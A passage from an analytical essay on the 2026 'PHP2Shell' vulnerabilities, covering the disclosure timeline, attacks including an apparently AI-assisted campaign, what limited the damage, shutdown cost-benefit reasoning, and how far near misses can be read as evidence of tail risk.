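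The attacker of 17 October may have stolen the details or found the flaw independently. Independent discovery is a serious risk when a flaw is kept secret for a long time. PHP took 71 days to release a public fix after Calif's report. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a flaw themselves, they have about a 51 per cent chance of finding it within 71 days (1 − 0.99⁷¹), compared with 26 per cent within 30 days. Calif and OpenAI reported the same weakness on the same day, which suggests that AI makes such coincidences more likely. However, they were working in the same programme, so the evidence is weaker than if two unrelated teams had found it.

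By 24 October an attack had succeeded against a researcher's decoy server. The worst damage publicly known came from what appeared to be a Chinese campaign using AI, which the security company Dream discovered on 25 October. The campaign had taken control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government, by combining the PHP flaws with another flaw. In late October SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the expected wave of attacks had not come. Some victims may not yet know that they were attacked, so the true number of compromised servers is probably higher than 25.

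On 19 November PHP fixed another seven critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them remained because the October fix was incomplete. That day's announcements in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describe the updates only as security releases and encourage users to install them.

### Preparation, improvisation and luck

The PHP response had some of each:

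| What limited the damage | Where it came from | What might have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff funded since May | Preparation | Volunteers would have had to do more of the repair |
| Early fixes for large hosts | Preparation | Their customers would have waited for the public release |
| Publishing a day early | Improvisation | Attackers would have had another day |
| Taking sites offline | Mostly improvisation | Those sites would have stayed exposed |
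| A leak only two days before the planned release | Luck | There might have been no finished fix for weeks |
| Attacks that were hard to carry out | Luck | Attackers could have hit unpatched sites in large numbers |

A leak becomes more likely near the end, when more companies receive the details, so the timing was not pure chance. But a leak could also have happened in August, when the team had only begun its repair.

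Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the private distribution of fixes with preventing many break-ins, but also writes, "We got lucky." As with Ukraine, we can judge how much each contributed by looking at how the unprepared fared. Many sites stayed unpatched for days or weeks, and most of them seem to have escaped too, which suggests that luck was the larger cause. One explanation is that the attack worked well on test machines but often failed on busy servers. Preparation probably would have mattered much more if the attack had been reliable.

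Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether defenders overreacted. The answer depends on the site and on what defenders knew on 20 October. Suppose that taking a government payments site offline costs £50,000 a day and that a break-in would cost £5m. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 1 per cent, which was a reasonable estimate given that the flaw was severe, had no fix and its details were leaking. If a break-in would cost only £100,000 and the shutdown cost were the same, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. So shutting down sensitive systems was sensible, but the same advice was probably too cautious for many ordinary websites.

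### Near misses as evidence

Neither event was a catastrophe, and two near misses provide little statistical evidence about tail risk. If each near miss has the same chance of turning into a catastrophe, two that did not would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above about 78 per cent. It would take 59 near misses without a catastrophe to rule out a chance above 5 per cent.

The usual argument for studying near misses is that catastrophes are too rare to learn from, so near misses are the only frequent evidence. This is a good argument if investigators look at why each near miss didn't become a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a disaster through the PHP flaws required three things: attackers with a working method before most large hosts had patched (30 per cent likely), a method reliable enough for busy servers (10 per cent), and an attacker who wanted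 to destroy data on a large scale rather than just steal it (20 per cent). Multiplying these gives a 0.6 per cent chance of disaster. If better AI raised the second figure to 50 per cent, the total would rise to 3 per cent. In October, some attackers were trying before the fix was public, so the first condition was close to being met. The difficulty of the attack was an important reason no disaster followed, and planners can't assume that the next flaw will be as hard to use.

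Near misses are easy to misread. People will find dozens a year if they count every alarming headline, but may find almost none if they count only events with proven victims, so they should settle the definition beforehand. For instance, they could count any flaw that somebody tried to exploit before a fix was public, in software on at least a million servers. People can also take a near miss as either a warning or reassurance. A manager whose unpatched site survived October by luck may conclude that patching can wait.

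The evidence also applies only to similar dangers. PHP2Shell provides some evidence about attacks on software that thousands of organisations share, but very little about self-sustaining agents or a nuclear crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is more relevant to self-sustaining agents.

At least one earlier attack on shared software pointed to a much worse one. WannaCry was more than a near miss, but it gave about six weeks' warning of NotPetya, which used the same Windows flaw while many machines were still unpatched. Attackers could have much longer to exploit the PHP flaws. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get regular updates. Cisco's security researchers estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the October fix.
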